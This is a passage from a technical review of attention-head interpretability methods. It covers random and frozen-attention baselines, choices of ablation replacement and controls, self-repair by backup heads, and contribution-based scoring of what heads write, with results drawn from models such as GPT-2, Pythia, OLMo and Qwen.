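| Following repeated tokens over several steps | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieving a value paired with a key | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
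| Log perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity on educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The model with frozen queries and keys solved the retrieval task with a previous-token head in its first layer and an induction head in its second.

An attention score, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j$, depends on the token vectors as well as on the query and key matrices. If those matrices are frozen at random values, training can still adjust the embeddings, value matrices and multilayer perceptrons until vectors that should match get a high score. This can't happen in MixiT, because its mixing ignores the token vectors. MixiT can do tasks in which a fixed mixture of the whole text is enough, but it can't look up one item among thirty.

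Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embeddings and the final matrix that turns vectors into predictions, leaving every layer in between random. With two layers and vectors of 1,024 entries, these models scored 100% on retrieving a value, adding numbers, adding with a modulus and balancing brackets. On the retrieval task, their attention patterns resembled those of induction heads. With vectors of 16 entries, retrieval accuracy fell to 7.5%, presumably because a small random network contains fewer useful directions for the embeddings to use.

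The input embeddings were essential for retrieval. Training them alone gave 100% accuracy, while training only the output matrix gave 17.7%. Dong and colleagues found that adding random layers to this kind of model reduced its accuracy on ten-digit addition from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight, as the vectors of different tokens became too similar.

### Why a pattern without trained attention weights may still matter

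The frozen models learned their attention patterns through the vectors that enter the head, so these results don't show that the architecture produces induction heads without training. An untrained control would make this clear, because the same random matrices would be unlikely to produce an induction head with untrained embeddings.

A model may still use a head whose attention weights were never trained. MixiT, whose attention can't respond to the text, scores only 11% on retrieval, but to find out whether a particular frozen head matters, one would have to ablate it.

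An attention pattern that exists before training can become useful later. Averaging under the causal mask gives the vectors in an untrained model some information about position, and later layers could learn to use it. Training would then change the components that read the head's output, while the head's own pattern would look no different from a randomly initialized head's.

Bracket matching is an extreme example, because a network can need a head's output to count open brackets even when the head's attention pattern is exactly the mask-only baseline. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer with completely uniform attention can generate correctly nested brackets of several types. The case with one type of bracket shows why uniform attention can be useful. Suppose an opening bracket contributes +1, a closing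 bracket −1, and a marker at the start 0. After the marker and the three brackets "(()", the average contribution is 1/4, and the marker's share of the average is also 1/4. Dividing the first by the second gives 1, the number of brackets still open.

Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on this kind of task. The models were at least 97% accurate, but most did not develop the expected attention pattern, in which each token attends to the last unclosed bracket. So if a head's attention pattern matches a null model's, that counts against the claim that training shaped where the head attends, but not against the claim that the model uses the head.

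### Learned gates can barely beat random ones

Training a component to route information doesn't guarantee that it does. Some efficient transformers add a small gate that predicts which tokens each head should read, so that the model can skip the rest. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) compared learned gates with fixed random gates in a 31-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text.

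When the gates and the model were trained together, learned gates gave a perplexity of 48.73 and random gates 49.83, averaged over three seeds. The same model without gates reached 37.32. Removing the learned gates after training, or replacing their scores with noise, made little difference, so the model did not rely on them.

The gates could learn when the rest of the model was frozen. Training only the gates on a finished model gave a perplexity of 37.29, compared with 46.86 for random gates, and nearly all of that improvement came in the first 500 steps. Aquino-Michaels argues that when the rest of the model can also change, it adapts to whatever gates it has and good gates lose most of their advantage, an effect the paper calls "routing absorption." The model had about 80 times as many parameters as the gates, which may have made this adaptation easier.

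An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B tested the explanation by letting different numbers of its 28 attention layers adapt during 5,000 steps of further training.

| Layers allowed to adapt | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.55 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.94 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.01 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.92 |

The gap shrank almost entirely because the models with random gates improved. This is good evidence that attention layers can compensate for poor routing, although the models had at most eight layers and were trained fairly briefly.

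Learned and random gates can also score the same because of a training failure. In one version of the experiment, the gates kept the 64 highest-scoring tokens and discarded the rest. Learned gates gave a perplexity of 71.22 and random ones 71.24. The hard cut-off had blocked the training signal, so the "learned" gates had learned nothing. This would have been easy to miss without the random comparison.

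These results apply to gates added on top of attention. The heads underneath had trained queries and keys in both conditions, so the small gap doesn't show that random attention is nearly as good as learned attention. The gap also doesn't justify dismissing a head in a finished model, because a model trained with random routing may learn a different solution, as in the fixed-pattern experiments.

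### Earlier checkpoints as a graded control

A random model differs from a trained one in everything that training changes, so earlier checkpoints of the same model allow finer comparisons. Pythia provides 154 checkpoints of each model, saved at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Two neighbouring checkpoints share an architecture and starting weights, and later in training most of their weights are nearly the same. A general increase in weight size is therefore unlikely to explain an abrupt change in a head's pattern between them.

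In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when models learn tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. They examined Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten training runs per size. For each prompt, they found the first checkpoint that predicted the right token and compared it with the previous checkpoint. Several heads, including a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to copy, had gone from nearly uniform attention to recognisable patterns.

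In one experiment, researchers copied attention patterns from a later training checkpoint into an earlier one, leaving the earlier model's value vectors and other weights unchanged. They patched one head at a time to find the 16 heads with the largest effect on the right answer. Patching those 16 together closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could therefore already use the information, but its heads weren't yet attending to the right positions.

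This connects a change in attention to a change in behaviour much more directly than a comparison with a random model could. Its main weakness is that the patched heads were chosen for their effect on the answer, so their combined effect is bound to look favourable. The natural benchmark is the effect of patching 16 heads chosen at random from the same layers.

Tracking a head through training without intervening on it gives weaker evidence, because many things improve together. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured performance by how well the distances between a model's vectors for the word predicted human ratings of how related its meanings were. In Pythia-14M, attention from the ambiguous word to the informative word before it rose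 in two third-layer heads at about the same time as performance. By the end of training, 76% of the ambiguous word's attention in one of these heads went to the informative word.

The logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85% of the variation in the model's performance, so any head whose attention to the previous word grew steadily during training would have correlated with performance, whether or not it helped. The informative word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would have scored well.

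Rivière and Trott tested for this by subtracting each head's usual attention to the previous token, and by inserting phrases such as "kind of" between the two words. The attention pattern persisted only partly in Pythia-14M's heads, while several heads in Pythia-410M still attended to the informative word. Ablating the candidate heads impaired performance, especially in the smaller model. Rivière and Trott also repeated their analysis of Pythia-14M's training on the model's other random seeds. This is a useful check because Baherwani and colleagues found that the same capability can appear at very different times in different runs. If a head is responsible for a capability, its pattern should appear earlier in runs that learn the capability earlier. A steady trend shared by all the runs would not produce that relationship.

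## Which controls does removing a head require?

Ablation, or removing a head, is the usual test of whether a model depends on that head. The experimenter must choose what to put in the head's place, where in the code to intervene, how to measure the damage, and which other heads to compare it with. A bad choice on any of these can create a false effect or hide a real one.

### What to put in the head's place

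Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of texts, often calculated separately for each token position. Resampling ablation substitutes the head's output on another text, chosen at random.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average, $\mu$, and the part that varies with the text, $\delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the second. Resampling swaps $\delta(x)$ for the same part from an unrelated text. If $V$ is the average squared length of $\delta(x)$, the average squared change in the head's output is

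$$\text{zero: } \|\mu\|^2 + V, \qquad \text{mean: } V, \qquad \text{resampling: } 2V .$$

Suppose a head outputs a single number, 11 on half of all texts and 9 on the other half. The average squared change in its output is 101 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling. Nearly all of the change from zero ablation comes from removing the constant 10, which contains no information about the text. Later layers were trained with that constant present, so removing it may do a lot of damage. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits this objection to Neel Nanda and uses mean ablation instead. Replacing the first layer's outputs with their averages raised the small model's squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so those heads contributed little that depended on the input.

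Zero ablation can also hide damage. A transformer rescales each token's final vector to a standard size before making a prediction. If removing a head shrinks that vector, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head most directly supported the correct token. The rescaling amplified the remaining signal on all of these tokens after zero ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 91% after resampling. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token.

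Mean ablation has the opposite weakness, because it keeps whatever the texts have in common. If a name belongs at the same position in every prompt, and a head always signals this, the average output still contains that signal. Resampling removes more of the original information but can add wrong information. If the other text is about a different person, resampling replaces the right name with a wrong one.

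Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They asked models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and intervened mostly on single neurons. If $m$ is the midpoint of a neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one, replacing the current value with $v$ gives a dose of

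$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the other statement's value. Suppose the neuron has a value of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which puts it four times as far from the midpoint as a full swap would. On the false statement the dose is +4, so an edit meant to remove the neuron's signal makes it four times as strong. Replacing the neuron's value with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0 on both statements.

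*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a head's output with the constant that reduces the model's performance least, rather than with an arbitrary one. Any remaining drop in performance is due to something in the head's output that no constant could replace.

Agreement between different ablation methods is reassuring. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads reduced it by 6.0%. If a head matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, it may supply something constant, which is poor support for a routing claim.

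Experimenters must also decide whether to let the attention patterns of later heads change in response to the removal. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) removes heads while holding all attention patterns at their original values, and reports results similar to those of ordinary ablation. Freezing the patterns would be the wrong test for GPT-2's head 4.11, because the induction heads that rely on it would keep the patterns that the ablation should disrupt.

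### Removing the right head

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the output projection had mixed the heads' results.

Suppose a layer has two heads whose results are the numbers 3 and 1, and the projection outputs their sum and their difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head should set its result to 0 before the projection, which gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first slice of the output instead gives (0, 2), and the 2 still depends on both heads.

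Huang compared the two methods on GPT-2 small with a copying task. Each prompt consisted of four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

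The faulty method produces a ranking that looks as plausible as the correct method's, so the code needs separate tests. Huang's tests check that the intervention changes only the intended head's slice of the projection's input, and that switching the intervention off restores the original output exactly.

### Measuring the damage

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the addition problems that Huang used for comparison. Accuracy on the addition problems was already zero, so it can't show any damage from removing a head. Accuracy on the copying prompts can fall, but only if the damage is large enough to make another word the model's first choice.

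The log-probability of the right answer has neither problem. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.412 on average, to a probability of about 29%, at which the right answer can easily still be the model's first choice.

This happens in larger models too. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested models on indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, removing five heads that attend to the repeated name changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. But the right name's lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95 logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

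The right token's logit is a risky measure by itself. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, recommends it alongside accuracy, partly because of a test in which removing nine heads from Pythia 1B lowered this logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu infers that later layers reconstruct much of what the heads had contributed. There is a simpler possibility. For each prompt,

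$$\text{loss} = \ln \sum_t e^{z_t} - z_{\text{right}},$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. If $z_{\text{right}}$ fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Lowering every logit by the same amount has no effect on the model's predictions, so most of the drop could be a general shift. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads did matter, but the logit probably exaggerates how much. Log-probabilities and differences between logits avoid this problem.

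### Random and layer-matched heads

Huang selected the five most important heads using half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. The random control consisted of 1,000 sets of five heads from anywhere in the model. The layer-matched control consisted of 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set, excluding the selected heads. Layer matching mattered because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, and removing heads there can affect all later layers.

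The table gives the average damage from removing one head, in nats of log-probability. The ranges cover the middle 90% of control sets.

| Measurement | Selected heads | Random heads | Layer-matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to copying, GPT-2 | 0.412 | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) |
| Damage to copying minus damage to addition, GPT-2 | 0.139 | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | not reported |
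| Damage to copying, DistilGPT2 | 0.586 | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Damage to copying minus damage to addition, DistilGPT2 | 0.492 | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) | not reported |

Removing the selected heads damaged copying more than removing any control set did, which gives p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws. The ranking of all 144 GPT-2 heads was also nearly the same in both halves of the data (correlation 0.974). The effect is therefore not an accident of the prompts used for selection. However, these figures average the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they don't show what would happen if all five were removed together.

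The evidence that GPT-2's heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Removing them also did about 0.27 nats of damage to addition. The damage to copying was 0.139 nats greater, but this difference was not clearly larger than that for random heads (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274), although the damage to copying still exceeded both controls. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed the test for specificity (p = 0.001).

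The locations of GPT-2's selected heads also suggest that removing them causes general damage. Four of them come before head 4.11, so they can't be the induction heads that use its output to continue repeated sequences. These four may instead process words in a way that nearly every task requires.

Addition was not an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 gave the right answer a typical probability of only 0.06%. Damage to a task that the model can't do is weak evidence about whether a head supports the model's other abilities. A task that the model does well but not perfectly would be a better comparison.

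Layer matching also works poorly when the selected heads are all in the first layer. One task in Xu's study was to continue sequences such as days or numbers. Removing OLMo 1B's five selected heads, all in the first layer, lowered its accuracy from 80.5% to zero. Removing five other heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Removing the selected heads did more damage than removing the average control set, but accuracy could not fall any further.

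Reporting an effect's distance from the controls in standard deviations can also mislead. In Xu's tests of head groups, removing one group from OLMo raised the loss by 1.85, which was 1.8 standard deviations from the controls. Removing another raised it by only 1.44, but this was 36 standard deviations away because that group's five control sets happened to give very similar results.

### Matching heads by what they attend to

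A head selected for its attention pattern will usually attend strongly to something, so it may be unfair to compare it with heads that barely attend to anything but the first token. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) addresses this problem in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text.

They ranked heads by their attention to the part of an image that a question was about. They varied the type of question, the image collection and the tokens from which they measured attention, which gave 12 sets of 100 heads. They then ran two tests on each set.

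- In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They subtracted the fall on images that didn't contain the answer.
- In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured whether the answer followed.

Masking is closer to a routing claim than ordinary ablation, because it blocks one route and leaves the heads free to read the text.

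The first control used 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. The second also drew each replacement from the same fifth of heads as the head it replaced, with heads ranked by their attention to images. The table shows how many of the selected sets beat all 20 control sets.

| Attention measured from | Masking, matched by layer | Masking, also matched by attention | Steering, matched by layer | Steering, also matched by attention |
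|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question tokens | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Answer tokens | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Matching by attention did not remove any of the masking effects. It allowed one more set to pass the masking test and four to pass the steering test, so a more closely matched control isn't always harder to beat. The steering passes are weak evidence, since results varied widely across the control sets and p can't fall below 0.048 with 20 draws. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched controls for the two sets with the largest masking effects. Both sets beat all 250, and the results remained significant after correction for testing 12 sets.

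The attention matching was imperfect because some layers had too few unselected heads with similar attention, so the experimenters used the nearest available ones. Masking the 100 heads with the most attention to images is a more convincing check. It had an effect of −0.002, compared with 0.126 for the best selected set, so strong attention to images was not enough to make heads necessary.

Kadir and Sonntag also found where the masked information was going. Blocking the best set of heads only at the question and answer options had an effect of 0.140, while blocking it only at the last token had no effect. The heads evidently move image information to the question's tokens, which explains why the wrong heads were chosen when attention was measured from the last token.

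Researchers can match heads on many other properties, and the choice of property can decide the result. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) studied head 26.28 in Gemma 4 31B. Removing it did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with similarly large output matrices. The size of its output matrix could therefore explain most of the extra damage in the first comparison. The head may still be important, since training may have given it a large output matrix because the model depends on what the head writes.

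Heads with similar attention can also differ in importance. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when removed.

### An unmatched control: the routing graph

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, propose a fast way to find the important routes through a model. Their method selects edges rather than whole heads, where an edge is one head's attention from one token to another.

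1. The model processes the prompt once. Each edge gets a score equal to its attention weight times the length of the value vector it carries. The method ignores attention to the first token and from a token to itself.
2. Starting from the last token, the method keeps the 15 incoming edges with the highest scores.
3. It repeats this from the tokens at the other end of those edges, for up to four steps.
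4. The experimenters set the selected attention weights to zero and rescale the remaining weights in each row to sum to 1. They then do the same to ten random sets with the same number of edges.

They measured the drop in the correct token's logit for induction prompts, and the drop in the correct name's lead over the incorrect one for indirect object identification.

| Task and model | Selected edges | Random edges | Prompts where random edges did at least as much damage |
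|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, GPT-2 Small | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 of 100 |
| Induction, GPT-2 Medium | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 of 100 |
| Induction, Pythia-410M | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 of 100 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 of 100 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Medium | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 of 100 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-410M | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 of 100 |

These gaps are so large that drawing more random sets would hardly change them. The problem is that Manvi and Tajreen sampled the random edges uniformly, without matching attention weights.

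The prompt "The cat sat. The cat" has six tokens, so each head has 15 edges between different tokens, and GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have 2,160. The method selects about 71 edges on a typical induction prompt, partly for their large weights. Most of 71 randomly chosen edges will have small weights, so removing them changes little. In a row with weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, for example, removing the smallest leaves 0.94 and 0.06, which is almost the same pattern. Removing the largest leaves 0.60 and 0.40, so each of the other tokens gets ten times as much attention.

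Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that part of the gap comes from removing more attention, and that they haven't measured how much. In addition, many of the selected edges end at the last token, where the model makes its prediction, but most random edges don't. An edge in the final layer that ends at an earlier token can't affect the prediction.

The results show that the selected edges matter more than typical ones, but not whether the method does better than picking strong edges that lead towards the answer. A fairer control would choose edges with similar weights and value vectors, in the same layers and ending at the same tokens. These edges would often have to come from other heads, because an attention row with one weight of 0.90 can't contain another edge of similar strength.

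The method has some independent support. On induction prompts, it almost always selected edges from head 4.11 and from two heads in the next layer that earlier work had linked to induction. It usually missed some of the other known heads, so even a large effect doesn't mean the method has found the whole mechanism.

### One recipe on four tasks and three models

Xu's study tested whether a head type that passes a well-matched ablation test in one model also matters in others. It compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on four tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a year later than a given one, continuing a sequence, and recalling which of two cities a person lives in.

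For each task and model, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, mean-ablated them, and compared the result with that of ablating random heads from the same layers. The table gives the group of heads whose ablation was most damaging and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name, −32 | Heads attending to the right name, −18 |
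| Later year | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | Heads attending to the first year, −1 (but −2.0 logits) | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Heads selected for self-attention, −38 | Heads selected for self-attention, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| City recall | Selected heads after excluding sinks, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

The table doesn't quite support Xu's conclusion that no two of the 12 cases share the same main cause at a similar strength. Previous-token heads were the main cause of city recall in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them eliminated about two fifths of each model's original accuracy.

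Removing previous-token heads on the indirect object task lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points, but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. A head type that is essential to a task in one model can be unnecessary or even harmful in another, so researchers need to repeat the ablation in each model.

The comparisons between groups are less reliable than they look in the table. OLMoE had eight previous-token heads, while the groups selected for particular tasks had five, so the small difference on the later-year task (6 points against 5) could be due only to the number of heads removed. Xu's table of results from ten random draws also leaves out the previous-token heads, although they are the main cause in five of the 12 cases.

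A test of city recall in Pythia shows why the direction of an effect matters. Removing the five heads that seemed to attend to the right city unexpectedly raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Those heads also attended to the wrong city, and four of them were mainly attention sinks. Xu then excluded heads that were mainly sinks and selected five others, and removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points. This exclusion did not work in OLMo, where some of the heads that were mainly sinks supported the task. Removing heads one at a time was the more reliable way to tell which ones helped.

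### Could other heads be compensating?

If removing a head doesn't hurt performance, another head may be compensating for it. Pythia's results on the indirect object task show how this could happen. Removing the heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. If the effects were independent, removing both groups would have lowered accuracy by 26 points, but it fell by 53. With the second group already gone, removing the first lowered accuracy by 20 points instead of raising it.

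This objection applies to many negative results. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed 96 heads one at a time from part of a translation model. Only eight removals had a statistically significant effect, and half of those improved the translations. Michel and colleagues called most heads redundant "given the rest of the model", which leaves open what those heads do in the intact model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect to compensate.

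Rushing and Nanda measured this self-repair for individual heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect. They estimated very roughly that rescaling the final vector could offset about 30% of a head's direct effect without any other component compensating.

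Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the rest isn't an active response either. Suppose a later neuron always subtracts 70% of whatever a head adds to the right token's logit. Removing a head that adds 1 also removes the 0.7 that the neuron subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron subtracts less because the head's signal is gone, which can look as if it is compensating for the missing head.

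To test this, they varied the signal gradually. The contributions of 68 out of 81 later components changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. If a backup switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Most of this evidence comes from one true-or-false task. On GPT-2's indirect object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule.

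*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also found a gradual response in GPT-2 small. As the experimenters reduced the main heads' output to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of normal, the backup heads' output grew to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its original size. Removing a backup head lowered the right name's lead by 0.047 in the intact model and by 0.104 after the main heads were removed. Matched random heads did not become more important in the same way.

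These explanations have different consequences for a routing claim. If a neuron always cancels most of a head's contribution, a small ablation effect accurately measures how much the model's answer depends on the head, but it is poor evidence that the head moves no information. If a backup takes over, the small effect also understates how much the intact model relies on the head.

One reply to the objection is that self-repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components are typically far more important than the rest, so they can often be identified even when self-repair substantially reduces their effect. This helps less with borderline heads, and it requires a sensitive measurement. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), removing a group of 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed many of its answers. For 85.5% of those answers, removing any one of the heads alone did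 not change the answer. But in the five models tested, removing individual heads still reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, which accuracy alone would have missed.

Another way to check a null result is to use several kinds of intervention. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. Zeroing selected heads, making their attention uniform and removing multilayer perceptrons all left its performance almost unchanged. This agreement makes it less likely that one faulty ablation method hid an effect, but other parts of the model could still have compensated for each intervention. The measurement may also be insensitive, so the test needs some other intervention that does lower the score.

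The most direct reply is to remove the suspected backups as well. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that measurements on single heads need not predict the effect of removing several together. If $E(A)$ and $E(B)$ are the losses in performance from removing heads $A$ and $B$ separately, their interaction is

$$E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

A positive interaction means that removing both heads does more damage than their separate effects suggest, as with the two groups in Pythia. Random pairs from the same layers are a useful control, because removing two unrelated heads may also do more damage than their separate effects suggest. If removing a head along with its likely backups does no more damage than removing similar random heads, compensation becomes a much less convincing defence of the claim. Without a test like this, researchers could cite compensation to dismiss any negative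 result for any routing claim.

It isn't clear how often the defence applies to the best-known routing heads. Rushing and Nanda had the impression, from what they call anecdotal evidence, that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired. Kamath and colleagues suspected the opposite in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

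## Does the head carry the content it is said to carry?

Head 23.12 of Qwen2.5-7B seems to support whatever answer the model is about to give, though it looked specific to arithmetic in a smaller test. When Quirke removed it in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, the right answers to arithmetic questions lost 0.26 nats of log-probability, about three times as much as the answers to any other kind of question. In a larger test, removing the head lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 on other tasks, mainly questions about clock times.

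A head may be necessary only because it supplies a constant or does general processing. To test whether a head carries particular content, researchers have to examine its output, or change that output and see whether the answer changes to match.

### When the most attended token contributes almost nothing

Suppose a head reads three tokens, and vectors have only two entries. The value vectors below already include the output projection.

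| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | (0, −0.1) | (0, −0.07) |
| Second | 0.20 | (1, 0) | (0.20, 0) |
| Third | 0.10 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.10) |

The head's output $o$ is the sum of the last column, (0.20, 0.03). Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure the share of the output that comes from token $j$ as

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot (a_j v_j)}{\|o\|^2} = a_j\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|}\cos(o, v_j),$$

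where $a_j$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ the value vector. The shares add up to 1, but a token that pushes against the output has a negative share. Here they are −5%, 98% and 7%. An attention plot would suggest that the head mainly reads the first token, but nearly all of its output comes from the second.

The first token cancels most of what the third token adds, and it takes attention weight that the other two would otherwise share. Attention to a sink can therefore affect the head's output even when the sink supplies almost no content.

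Real sinks resemble this one. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that a sink's value vector typically has 5% to 30% of the usual length for its head and points slightly away from the other value vectors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks suppress weak signals instead of just absorbing spare attention.

To test their measure, they ranked tokens in four language models, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded the change in perplexity. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention identified them worst. The main test never removed sinks, so sinks alone can't explain why attention ranked tokens poorly.

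A heavily attended token can contribute little to the output in some layers and most of it in others. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined sinks inside images in models that read both images and text. In models whose layers can all attend to the whole input, these sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Gemma 4 also has layers that attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the usual sink in the text. In those layers, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and supplied most of the output.

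### What the head writes towards the answer

A token can supply most of a head's output without supporting the answer. In the example, if only the second entry of the output affects the right answer's logit, the second token contributes nothing to that logit, although it supplies 98% of the output.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by what they write towards the answer. If $u$ is the vector that the model uses to calculate the right token's logit, token $j$ contributes

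$$\phi_j = u \cdot (a_j W_O v_j)$$

through a given head. They illustrate this with a question whose answer, "Yuki", the model must infer from a mention of the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3.

One study scored each head by adding up its contributions from the relevant sentence and subtracting the average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text. It then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries with average queries. In Qwen3-8B, the unmodified model scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. Disabling the top 50 heads lowered this to 0.000, while disabling 50 heads chosen by an earlier attention-based method lowered it to 0.292. Disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

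Disabling heads that support the right answer should hurt performance, so the selection might seem circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that supported the answer mainly from text outside the relevant sentence. Performance stayed close to normal, so the effect of disabling a head depended on where its contribution came from as well as on whether it supported the answer.

Measuring what heads write had a less consistent advantage in a fairer comparison, which used the same calculation but replaced $\phi_j$ with attention weights. Disabling the 50 heads that attention weights selected in Qwen3-8B lowered the model's score to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, attention weights alone selected the more damaging set of 20 heads. A head's score also counts only what the head adds directly to the answer's logit. A previous-token head such as GPT-2's 4.11 could score near zero because its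 output matters mainly to later heads.

### When researchers can read the routing weights directly

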